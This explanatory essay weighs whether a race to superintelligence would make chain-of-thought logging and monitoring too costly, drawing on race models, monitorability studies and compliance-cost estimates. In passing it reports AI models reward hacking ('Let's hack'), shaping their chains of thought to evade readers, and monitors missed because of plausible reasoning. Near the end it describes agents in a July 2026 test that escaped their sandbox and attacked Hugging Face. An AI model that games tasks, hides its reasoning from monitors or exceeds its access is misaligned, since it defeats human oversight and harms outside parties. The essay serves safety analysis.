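# Would a race to superintelligence make safety measures such as explanation logging too costly to adopt?

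## What explanation logging is and what "too costly" can mean

Explanation logging means recording, in language people can read, the reasons an AI system gives or forms for each step it takes, so that people or other systems can check them. This safety measure gives developers a chance to notice that a system is cheating on a task or working towards something nobody asked for. It also has costs, and people disagree over whether these would be too high for developers in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work.

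Suppose two companies train about equally capable AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as writing and testing software with little supervision. One company has its agent write out its reasons before each action, keeps everything the agent writes, and runs another AI system that reads along and holds back any action that looks wrong. Its rival does none of this. The first company pays for more computing power, its agent waits while the checker reads, and some of its engineers work on the checker instead of improving the agent.

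If the agents do office work, the careful company may have to charge a little more. But if they do AI research, the companies may be at the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the research faster. A rival a few weeks ahead might pull further ahead every month until it holds a decisive lead, an advantage so large that nobody can catch up or resist. The careful company would have lost the race because it accepted a delay that seemed minor at the time.

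### Writing the reasons down, keeping them, reading them

Explanation logging has three parts: getting the system to reason in readable text, storing the text, and having a person or a program read it. A company can do some of these and skip the rest.

The closest thing in use today to a log of a model's reasoning is the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes for itself before it acts or answers. Nearly all leading systems are transformers, which produce text in small pieces called tokens and compute each one by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that, because of this design, any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. Information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a result computed near the top can return to the lower layers, where later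 steps can build on it, only if the model writes it out as a token and reads that token back in. On easier tasks models often write out their reasons without needing to, but a developer can rely much less on that tendency.

Developers mostly reward a reasoning model for its final answer, not its chain of thought, so training puts little direct pressure on the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task.

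Companies adopted the chain of thought because it makes models better at hard problems. A company with a reasoning model therefore already has this part of the log at no extra cost, as long as readable text remains a good medium for reasoning. The alternative is opaque reasoning, which is computation inside the model that never appears as text. Looped transformers would allow more opaque reasoning because they pass their internal state through the same layers several times before writing the next token.

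Storing the text is ordinary logging, which Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, describe as recording a program's actions in a file just before or just after they happen. Designers have to plan for it, because an AI system keeps no record of a decision unless they build it to, as Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) observe in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*. A doctor, by contrast, can still explain a diagnosis when the patient sues, even after giving no reasons at the time.

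A monitor is a person or model that reads an agent's logged reasoning and actions to detect misbehaviour. It is usually a model, because agents write far more than people could read. A monitor can block a suspicious action, substitute a safer one or pass the case on for closer review. It can also read the logs overnight so that the agent doesn't have to wait, but then it can't prevent anything the agent did during the day.

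A system's monitorability is how well a monitor can tell, from the system's reasoning and actions, what it is doing and why. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure two components of it. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the chains of thought of five models on hard problems that those models had solved. All five averaged above 95% of the maximum on both measures. These scores reflect the models' default behavior, and the study did not test models that were trying to evade a reader.

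### Why an untrue explanation can still be evidence

An explanation that is readable and looks complete may not be the true one. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that people are notoriously bad at reconstructing the reasons for their own decisions, and a language model can do part of its work inside its layers and leave it out of the text. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it matches the computation that produced the answer. Nobody can yet read that computation well enough to check the match directly. Many researchers skip over this problem. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought (244 of 1,000) also treat them as a way of interpreting the model.

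One common test gives a model a question too hard for it, together with a clue to the answer. If the model answers correctly, it must have used the clue, and researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions doing so. With this test, Anthropic found unfaithful chains of thought in its Claude models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the test with 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of which the models could decode only by working in text. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports 21,272 runs with these harder clues, including three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

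METR also built a detector, a model that saw the question and the chain of thought but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, easy clues included, even when the text contained no admission of this. METR's researchers suggest treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than testimony. Its contents can reveal a dangerous plan even if they weren't meant to explain it, and a complex plan probably requires such notes. The detector also wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest runs. At that rate, a company with a million honest runs a day would have 38,000 false alarms to review daily, which would add to the cost of logging.

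I would not lean too hard on these numbers, though.

METR ran the test on models from 2025, and some newer ones have far more control over what they write in their chain of thought. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* summarises the system card, or published test report, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On reasoning of roughly a thousand tokens, Astra followed instructions to modify its chain of thought in 60.9% of cases, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained no chain of thought. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI's Pachocki and his co-authors (2026) expect models' chains of thought to become harder to monitor as developers scale the models up.

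A fuller log does not always help the monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian magazine report, describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked GPT-6 Astra's work. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it read only the record of actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of cases nor a cause, so the result suggests that plausible reasons can make a monitor miss violations, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

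### Five costs that the debate runs together

A measure's safety tax is everything a developer gives up to adopt it. For logging, this can include computing power, response time, capability, calendar time and secrets, and a race affects these quite differently.

Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions such as loan refusals comprehensible, were itemising bills like this before reasoning models existed. Beaudouin and colleagues list seven costs of explanations:

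- designing the explanation function
- lost accuracy
- creating and storing audit logs
- exposed trade secrets
- conflict with security and other policy aims
- less freedom to decide differently in future
- slower innovation

Most of these also apply to AI agents. The loss of future freedom, which comes from being expected to stick to the reasons one gives, matters more to courts and government agencies than to AI companies.

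Computing power is the most literal cost. Beaudouin and colleagues call decision logs very costly and mention a proposed recorder for self-driving cars that could hold only the last three hours of driving. An agent's written reasoning needs much less storage than a car's sensor readings, so for language models the larger expense is probably running the monitor, which is itself a model.

Response time is not among the seven. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a survey of the field by Saeed and Omlin (2021), does raise it, noting that some explanations have to arrive promptly if the user is to react to the decision. With agents, the delay comes mainly from checking before the agent acts, so a company that checks afterwards avoids it.

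Lost capability is harder to see because nobody is billed for it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that a duty to explain might cause a system to reject a good solution because it can't be reduced to factors people understand. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of money laundering, where authorities seize less than 1% of criminal transfers. Banks cite explainability as one reason for not introducing AI systems that would detect more of them.

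In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposes measuring such losses by how much extra computing the safer model needs to match the less safe one. If it has to produce two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. The same method works for the monitorability tax, which is the extra computing or lost capability that a developer accepts to keep a model's reasoning easier to check.

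Calendar delay is how long a measure postpones the next system. It can shrink with practice. Leike recalls that turning GPT-3 into a model that followed instructions took about nine months, and that OpenAI could later do the same in three by reusing data and code. Slower responses can also cause calendar delay. When agents do AI research and each step waits for the one before, a check that adds 10% to the time of every step adds about five weeks to a year's work. So a delay per step that an office customer wouldn't notice could decide which developer reaches superintelligence first.

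Finally, explanation logging risks exposing trade secrets. A log of an agent's full reasoning contains whatever the agent was working on, which at an AI company may be an unreleased training method. Doshi-Velez and colleagues thought the risk to trade secrets was manageable, because an outsider can vary a system's inputs and watch the outputs without seeing its internal workings. That approach suits explaining a loan refusal, but it is less help with a reasoning log, where the explanation itself is the sensitive material.

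This older literature contains few cost figures. Doshi-Velez and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was little data on what explanations cost, and in 2021 Saeed and Omlin still called research on the economics of explanations sparse.

### Not worth the price, or beyond a competitor's means

"Too costly" can mean that a measure costs more than it is worth. Doshi-Velez and colleagues apply this test to requirements to explain decisions. Hospitals make new doctors justify their decisions to senior colleagues, but stop once the doctors have enough experience that the time would be better spent on patients. Requiring a smart toaster to explain why the bread is ready would bring almost no benefit and might keep the toaster off the market. Proof that a loan system does not discriminate may be worth both the expense and a small loss of accuracy. Beaudouin and colleagues state the general rule that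 explanations are socially useful only when their total benefits exceed their total costs. By that standard, a log that might catch an AI agent sabotaging safety research could justify a very large expense.

"Too costly" can also mean that a company can't pay for a measure without falling behind its competitors, even if the measure is well worth having. Sarkar (2022) writes in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that even when the costs of explanation can be justified, "they cannot always be borne." The company that checks an agent pays for the checking, but most of the benefit of a safer agent goes to the public. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can switch easily.

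How large a safety burden a company can bear depends on what decides the race. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) separates competition on performance, cost and date. He imagines a world in which the first system past some threshold improves itself so rapidly that its owner gains control of the future. In that world, a project loses if its system takes 100 days longer to build, even if the system is twice as capable at half the price. In a world where AI takes over the economy gradually over decades, the same delay hardly matters, and price and quality decide the winner. A leading developer's break-even tax is the largest safety tax it can bear and still arrive first. In Kokotajlo's fast scenario, that tax is measured almost entirely in days, so a developer with a 60-day lead could adopt an expensive log more easily than a log that delayed its system.

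## The case that a race would push safety measures out

The argument that a race would push out explanation logging does not depend on developers being reckless or doubting the danger. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. Safety measures cost speed.
2. Small differences in speed decide who leads.
3. Each racer cares more about leading than about the risk it adds by taking less care.
4. No racer can bind the others to take the same care.

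If all four are true, a developer that adopts explanation logging falls behind one that doesn't. Every developer can foresee this, so none of them adopts it.

The conclusion depends on every premise. If logging didn't slow development, even a ruthless developer could keep it. If a few weeks' difference didn't decide who led, a careful developer could finish later and still do well. A developer that feared an accident more than defeat would keep its log and accept second place. And if developers could hold each other to a common rule, logging would slow them all equally and nobody would fall behind, which is the hope behind proposals for binding regulation.

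Recursive self-improvement would make small differences in speed matter more. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that a one-month pause at OpenAI would let its competitors gain about a month on it today, but several months if AI did all of a competitor's research.

Companies in a race may all skip a safety measure even if they would prefer that everyone adopt it. Imagine two companies that would each rather both log than neither. Each would most like to skip logging while the other pays for it, and would least like to be the only one paying. Each is better off skipping whatever the other does, so both skip, and both like the result less than if both had logged. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Understanding the danger doesn't remove the dilemma. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes teams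 that understand how hard it is to make AI safe and still divert resources from safety to beat the competition.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this reasoning mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 for no precautions and 1 for total safety. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, treats capability as how quickly a firm could develop the technology if it took no precautions. Under this interpretation, taking more precautions slows a team down.

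The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

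Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. For two teams that know each other's capability, the derivation is short. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ and its safety level s. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. To overtake, the follower has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, and winning at that level is worth just under s − Δ. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

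s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles the safety level to 0.4. If the lead is 0.6 and the enmity 0.5, dividing the lead by the enmity gives 1.2, so the leader can choose total safety.

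With the same lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the teams face a prisoner's dilemma. When the leader's safety is 0.4, the race is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the follower. Both teams would prefer that the leader choose total safety and the follower stay behind, which would raise those values to 1 and 0.5. But the follower could then win with its own safety just under 0.8, which is worth more to it than 0.5. Because the follower has no way to promise that it won't do this, the leader cuts its precautions.

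A developer's break-even tax therefore depends on its rivals' caution as well as its lead. In this example, the leader can still arrive first with a safety level of 0.4 only because the follower has a level of 0.2. If the follower took no precautions, the leader could adopt a level of only 0.2 to do so.

This result is weaker than the four premises seem to imply. A developer with any lead keeps some safety measures, presumably those that protect it most for each day of delay. Explanation logging could survive a race if it caused little delay compared with other precautions. A developer might also keep a form of logging that barely slows its work, such as reading the logs overnight, and drop a form that makes its agents wait.

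### More teams, and teams that know more

In the model, lower enmity always reduces the danger, and so does a wider spread of capability. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by cutting precautions. When μ is close to 0, capability hardly matters and the teams take no precautions.

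The danger also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, the equilibria give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, partly because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

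Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, complete ignorance of teams' capabilities is never more dangerous than having information about them. A leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions, while teams that know nothing must choose one safety level for every situation they might be in. At low enmity and low μ, however, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

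In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" described AI researchers as close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Developers now release models every few months and outsiders compare them in public, so today's race is probably closer to the case where all developers know each other's capabilities.

Secrecy is not an obvious remedy. Armstrong and colleagues warn that it can interfere with the trust an agreement needs, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race would promote secrecy, making public debate about the risks harder. If rivals exchanged explanation logs, each could see that the other was taking care, but would also learn how close the other was to superintelligence.

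### How much danger a racer would accept

The model leaves open how high enmity is in practice. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give a reason why it might not need to be high among all competitors. If a technology brings growth but is dangerous, the countries most willing to take shortcuts on safety get ahead, even if no catastrophe follows. Suppose two economies start out equal, and the careful one grows by 5% a year while the careless one grows by 10%. After ten years, the careless economy is about 60% larger and has more money for the next stage of the race. The race therefore selects for recklessness even if no country changes its attitude to safety. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that more conscientious countries and companies may then lower their standards to keep up.

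Enmity between states could be very high. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated defeat as worse than the risk of nuclear war. They think similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. They contrast this with Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project physicist, who set the acceptable risk of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

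In the Armstrong model, a state needs very little enmity to exceed Compton's limit. Suppose a state can either win for certain while running a risk r of disaster, or let a perfectly safe rival win. Winning is worth 1 − r and losing is worth 1 − e, where e is the state's enmity, so the state accepts any risk smaller than its enmity. It would keep to Compton's limit only if its enmity were no more than 0.000003. With an enmity of just over 0.1, a fairly mild dislike of losing, it would accept a 10% risk. If it expects its rival to be careless too, it will accept more risk.

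Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that states could agree to a moratorium. Militaries want many of the capabilities that would count as warning signs under one, such as hacking, and without a way to verify a treaty, each side would fear that the other was working in secret. They instead propose deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival project aimed at dominance.

The claim about risk tolerance is a prediction from an analogy, and a slogan is poor evidence of what leaders would do when faced with a 10% estimate. But some officials already talk as if losing the race were close to the worst outcome. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because China wouldn't join it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him: "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters."

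### What people at the companies say

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of his co-founders. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The letter argues that no company or country can slow AI development alone.

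Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories blame "intense competitive pressure". One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls racing forward at all costs absurd, given the stakes. But he also says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research", even though he doesn't think greatly accelerating this research is the right thing for researchers to do collectively.

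In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. A company that thinks this way has a reason to race even if it feels no enmity in the model's sense, because it expects a rival's AI to be more dangerous than its own. If several companies each believe they are the careful one, all of them will race. Amodei now wants the companies to slow down together, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support.

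These statements are good evidence that people at the companies feel the pressure, but weaker evidence that a company has no choice, since it is convenient for a company to believe it would slow down if the others did. Mills reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations, which presses them to keep offering better models. Karpf observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic complains about the race and is currently winning it.

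This matters because, in the Armstrong model, a clear leader has some room to slow down and can use its lead to work on safety and still finish first. The companies can also influence whether any rules bind them. In the September Axios report, the New York legislator Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. If he is right, OpenAI's opposition is part of the reason no rule binds the companies in the race.

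Pachocki himself writes that OpenAI will withhold further scaling on its own as needed, and that he expects voluntary slowdowns to become common. So "no company can slow down alone" is too strong. It is more defensible to say that a company can slow down alone by about as much as its lead allows, which is very little if it has close rivals.

### If some safety makes a developer faster

In their model, Armstrong and colleagues subtract a team's safety from its capability, so every precaution lowers the team's chance of winning. That assumption is the easiest part of the model to challenge, because a developer also needs its AI to do what it asks. Pachocki gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers. It made models better aligned and was key to training the first AI assistants. He expects general AI progress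 to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". A company can't safely leave its research to AI agents unless it can tell whether they are cheating.

Suppose we change the model so that the first 0.3 of safety doesn't slow a team down, and only precautions beyond that do. No team then gains anything by going below 0.3, however much it hates its rivals. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.5 and still win, compared with 0.2 in the original model. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to 50%. That is still a terrible risk, but 0.3 of the leader's 0.5 now comes from precautions that a race would not push out.

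Companies may even be putting fewer resources into safety than would serve their own interests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that shifting resources into alignment and safety work would be "selfishly good for the individual labs". If he is right, companies could do some more safety work without falling behind in the race.

History offers some support for the opposite view. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an essay on the website of a book about the dangers of superintelligence, points to Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and to Boeing, whose managers played down a flaw in the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies remain giants of their industries. The examples are selective, because they leave out companies that cut corners and went bankrupt.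 But they do suggest that the precautions at risk are those that protect people other than the customer. Volkswagen's customers could still drive their cars while the public breathed the extra fumes.

Explanation logging protects both the developer and other people. A log that shows an agent faking its test results keeps the developer from relying on bad research, which gives the developer a selfish reason to keep logging. Catching a rare attempt at sabotage that might harm the whole world mostly benefits other people, and a monitor good enough to do that may cost much more.

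A developer could also keep the log and ignore what it reveals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which a developer can safely handle AI only up to some level of capability. When its AI is about to pass that level, the developer has to hold back. A log can reveal that this point has come, but that helps only if the developer then delays, and a developer in a race has a strong reason not to. The race also shortens the time for safety research at each stage. If a new generation of AI arrives twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the old one for safety work.

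### If the race has many rounds

In the model, teams choose a safety level once and the race then ends. Real developers release one system after another and can see some of what their rivals do. *To regulate or not* (2019) therefore models a race as a series of development steps. A developer that follows safety procedures pays a cost at every step and moves at normal speed, while one that ignores them moves faster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same game and divides the market among developers in each round in proportion to their speed.

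Suppose the race takes 30 steps and the careless developer is one and a half times as fast as its careful rival. It takes 60% of the market in every round and finishes when the rival has completed 20 steps. The careless developer now benefits during the race as well as at the end, which increases the pressure to drop safety measures. However, *To regulate or not* also assumes that the risk falls on the careless developer alone. A company has a stronger reason to take care if its accident would ruin only itself than it does in the Armstrong model, where everyone shares the disaster.

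When developers decide repeatedly whether to log, one can also choose to log only as long as its rival does. A rival that stops logging gains a temporary advantage but then loses the benefits of mutual caution. This can keep both developers careful if each can see whether the other is logging and enough of the race remains for the loss to matter.

People playing such games react to each other, though not always in a way that favours caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on their opponent's earlier choices and partly on their position in the race. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. We can't infer from an idealised game how a company's board or a government would behave with far more at stake. But the result fits the Armstrong model, in which the leader cuts its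 precautions because the follower is willing to gamble.

The threat to stop cooperating also weakens near the end of the race. If one more advance would give a developer a decisive lead, its rivals would have no later round in which to punish it for dropping precautions. Developers who expect each other to drop precautions at that point have less reason to keep them in the round before. A race with many rounds would therefore most resemble the one-round model near its end, when the AI systems are most capable and an explanation log would be most needed.

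## The case that the costs are small or repay themselves

The race argument fails if precautions cost too little to change who wins. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates what precautions would cost the United States in a race with China. He considers those in the safety laws American politicians were then debating, chiefly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could.

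### Four and a half days

Alexander first estimates the cost of testing. He puts METR's spending at about $5 million a year and that of Apollo Research, another nonprofit that tests AI models, at about $15 million. Companies pay higher salaries, so he allows $25 million for a developer to do similar work itself. He guesses that training GPT-6 would cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing would be at most a thousandth of the total.

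People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, about 1% of the cost of training. He adds perhaps another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, which safety advocates are likely to ask for next, bringing the total to 1–2%.

He compares this with America's lead over China in computing power, which he puts at tenfold. If every training run costs 2% more, a budget that would have paid for a model ten times the size of China's best now pays for one about 9.8 times the size (10 ÷ 1.02).

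This loss is easier to judge as time. Suppose the computing power used to train leading models grows fivefold a year. It then grows by 2% in about four and a half days (ln 1.02 ÷ ln 5 of a year). Alexander concedes that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, and 10% growth takes about three weeks. At the same rate, America's tenfold lead equals about 17 months of growth.

Alexander thinks anyone who cares about the race should worry about chip exports first. He cites projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at the usual rate, it would add ten times as much, and if America also allowed sales of advanced chips to China, only about twice as much. The drop from ten to two is a factor of five, or a full year of growth. The total lead would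 shrink more slowly, because these figures cover only new computing power. Alexander points out that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, such as the White House adviser David Sacks, wanted to loosen the export controls. That is a fair criticism of the opponents, but it doesn't reduce the burden of the rules.

A delay matters more in a race between companies. Losing three weeks would barely reduce America's 17-month lead, but a developer whose closest rival is two weeks behind would lose first place. Alexander's list of duties also leaves out recording and checking a model's reasoning. Logging costs grow with use because a developer pays for logging whenever an agent works, whereas it tests a model only a few times before release.

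Alexander draws a similar distinction. He thinks Colorado's AI Act of 2024 could do real damage, because it makes schools, hospitals and small businesses carry out yearly assessments of the AI they use. A fixed cost per training run, by contrast, falls on a few very rich companies.

### What the budget line leaves out

Rohit Krishnan, who writes about economics and technology, accepts most of these points in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* but rejects the conclusion. He argues that the 1–2% figure is right only if a company can keep its safety work separate from the rest of its work, and that no organisation can, because every extra group that must be consulted slows the others down. For example, Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but he thinks the strain it puts on the business is far greater than 2.5%. He adds that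 Facebook presumably considers the strain worthwhile, since the lawyers also keep it out of trouble.

If Krishnan is right, a developer with 2% less computing power than it could have had stays four and a half days behind where it would have been, while one that does everything 2% more slowly falls another week behind every year.

Speed would matter most under recursive self-improvement. Krishnan sees a tension in Alexander's position, which treats self-improvement as important enough to worry about but not important enough for speed to matter. Alexander answers that a lead of a year or more can absorb a delay of weeks. That is a good answer for America in 2025, but a poor one for a company with close rivals. Krishnan's objection is strongest if AI improves itself without human involvement, which he thinks is fairly unlikely.

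Krishnan's Facebook example illustrates the strain but gives no figure for it. Unlike a legal department, a log that a monitor reads overnight can't forbid anything. The friction from logging should depend mostly on what happens after an alarm. Under rules that OpenAI set out in August 2026, staff who receive a severe alert about an agent have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. A research team would barely notice the monitor if this happened once a year, but if it happened several times a week, they would probably feel about it much as Krishnan imagines Facebook's managers feel about the lawyers.

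Krishnan also doubts that the brilliant 22-year-olds AI companies want to hire would welcome more compliance, though this is an impression. A reader who commented on his essay had a different impression. He said that most of the strong researchers he knew wanted people to build advanced AI with some care, and that many of them had ended up at Anthropic.

A developer could settle much of this disagreement with an experiment. It could give half its research teams a monitor that blocks suspicious actions, leave the other half without one, and compare how long they take to finish similar projects. If the monitored teams use 2% more computing power and finish about 2% later, Alexander's method works. If they finish 10% later, Krishnan is right that the budget leaves out most of the cost. To estimate the cost of laws, a developer could record any release delays and the hours that engineers outside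 the safety team spend on compliance.

### What compliance has cost so far

Some of these laws are now in force. The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, although artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that enforcement would start only a year later. SB 53's main duties took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). But no developer or regulator appears to have published a measured cost of complying with either. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the European duties, gives no estimate and says only that dealing with the most serious risks "merits significant investment of time and resources," according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*.

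The available estimates are low. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost of the strictest version of the proposed EU rules at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, made this estimate before the law was final.

A critic's estimate is lower still. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that official forecasts of compliance costs may be too optimistic. It reports estimates, obtained by asking several language models, that a developer would need between 1,070 and 2,810 hours to comply with the RAISE Act in the first year. Even at $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to about $560,000, a small fraction of what Alexander allowed for testing alone. Language models' guesses are weak evidence, however, and hours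 of paperwork don't include the friction that worries Krishnan.

Gounardes and Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsors, argue in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025) that rules like the act's must be possible to follow, because Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers volunteered to follow the EU code. The signatures suggest that these companies expected to manage the cost, but they don't show how large that cost is. Developers that refused to sign would also still have had to comply with the law in some other way.

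Even a good measurement of SB 53's compliance costs would be weak evidence about the cost of explanation logging. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law with an earlier California bill that would have required yearly independent audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. SB 53 requires no such audits and allows 15 days for the reports. It may therefore be cheap to comply with partly because it leaves out the expensive duties.

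### Care as a way to go faster

Safety work might also help a developer win the race. Alexander thinks it is too early to know whether safety rules would slow America down or speed it up relative to China. SB 53, for instance, makes developers report how they protect unreleased models, and protections that keep a hostile AI from escaping can also keep out Chinese spies. Krishnan partly agrees. He thinks much of what people call AI safety is ordinary engineering, because customers want a model that does what they ask and doesn't make things up.

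Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, took this further in 2023. He argued that a developer's ability to use its most advanced system might depend on its ability to align it. If experts thought a system had a 10% chance of destroying humanity, he did not believe that governments, the public or the developer's own board would allow its release. He cited covid as a precedent, since most people paid little attention to the virus in February 2020 but America had locked down within weeks. He expected the response to advanced AI to be just as clumsy and just as intense, so a developer that couldn't show clearly that its system was safe would be unable to release it. He concluded that anyone who wanted to win the race should spend much more on alignment.

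A company would struggle to deploy a model across the economy if it couldn't stop the model from breaking the law, so the argument doesn't depend on fears of extinction.

The argument that pressure from customers and the public will favor safety measures is weak because it applies only to released systems. In a race driven by self-improvement, a developer gains its advantage by using AI for its own research, and customers and the public can't object to a system they don't know exists. Inside the company, the incentive for safety measures has to come from the developer's need for results it can trust.

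### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 showed how useful recorded reasoning can be to a developer. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents were not supposed to have access to the internet or to each other. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were copies of an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release.

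Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the attack during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their chains of thought.

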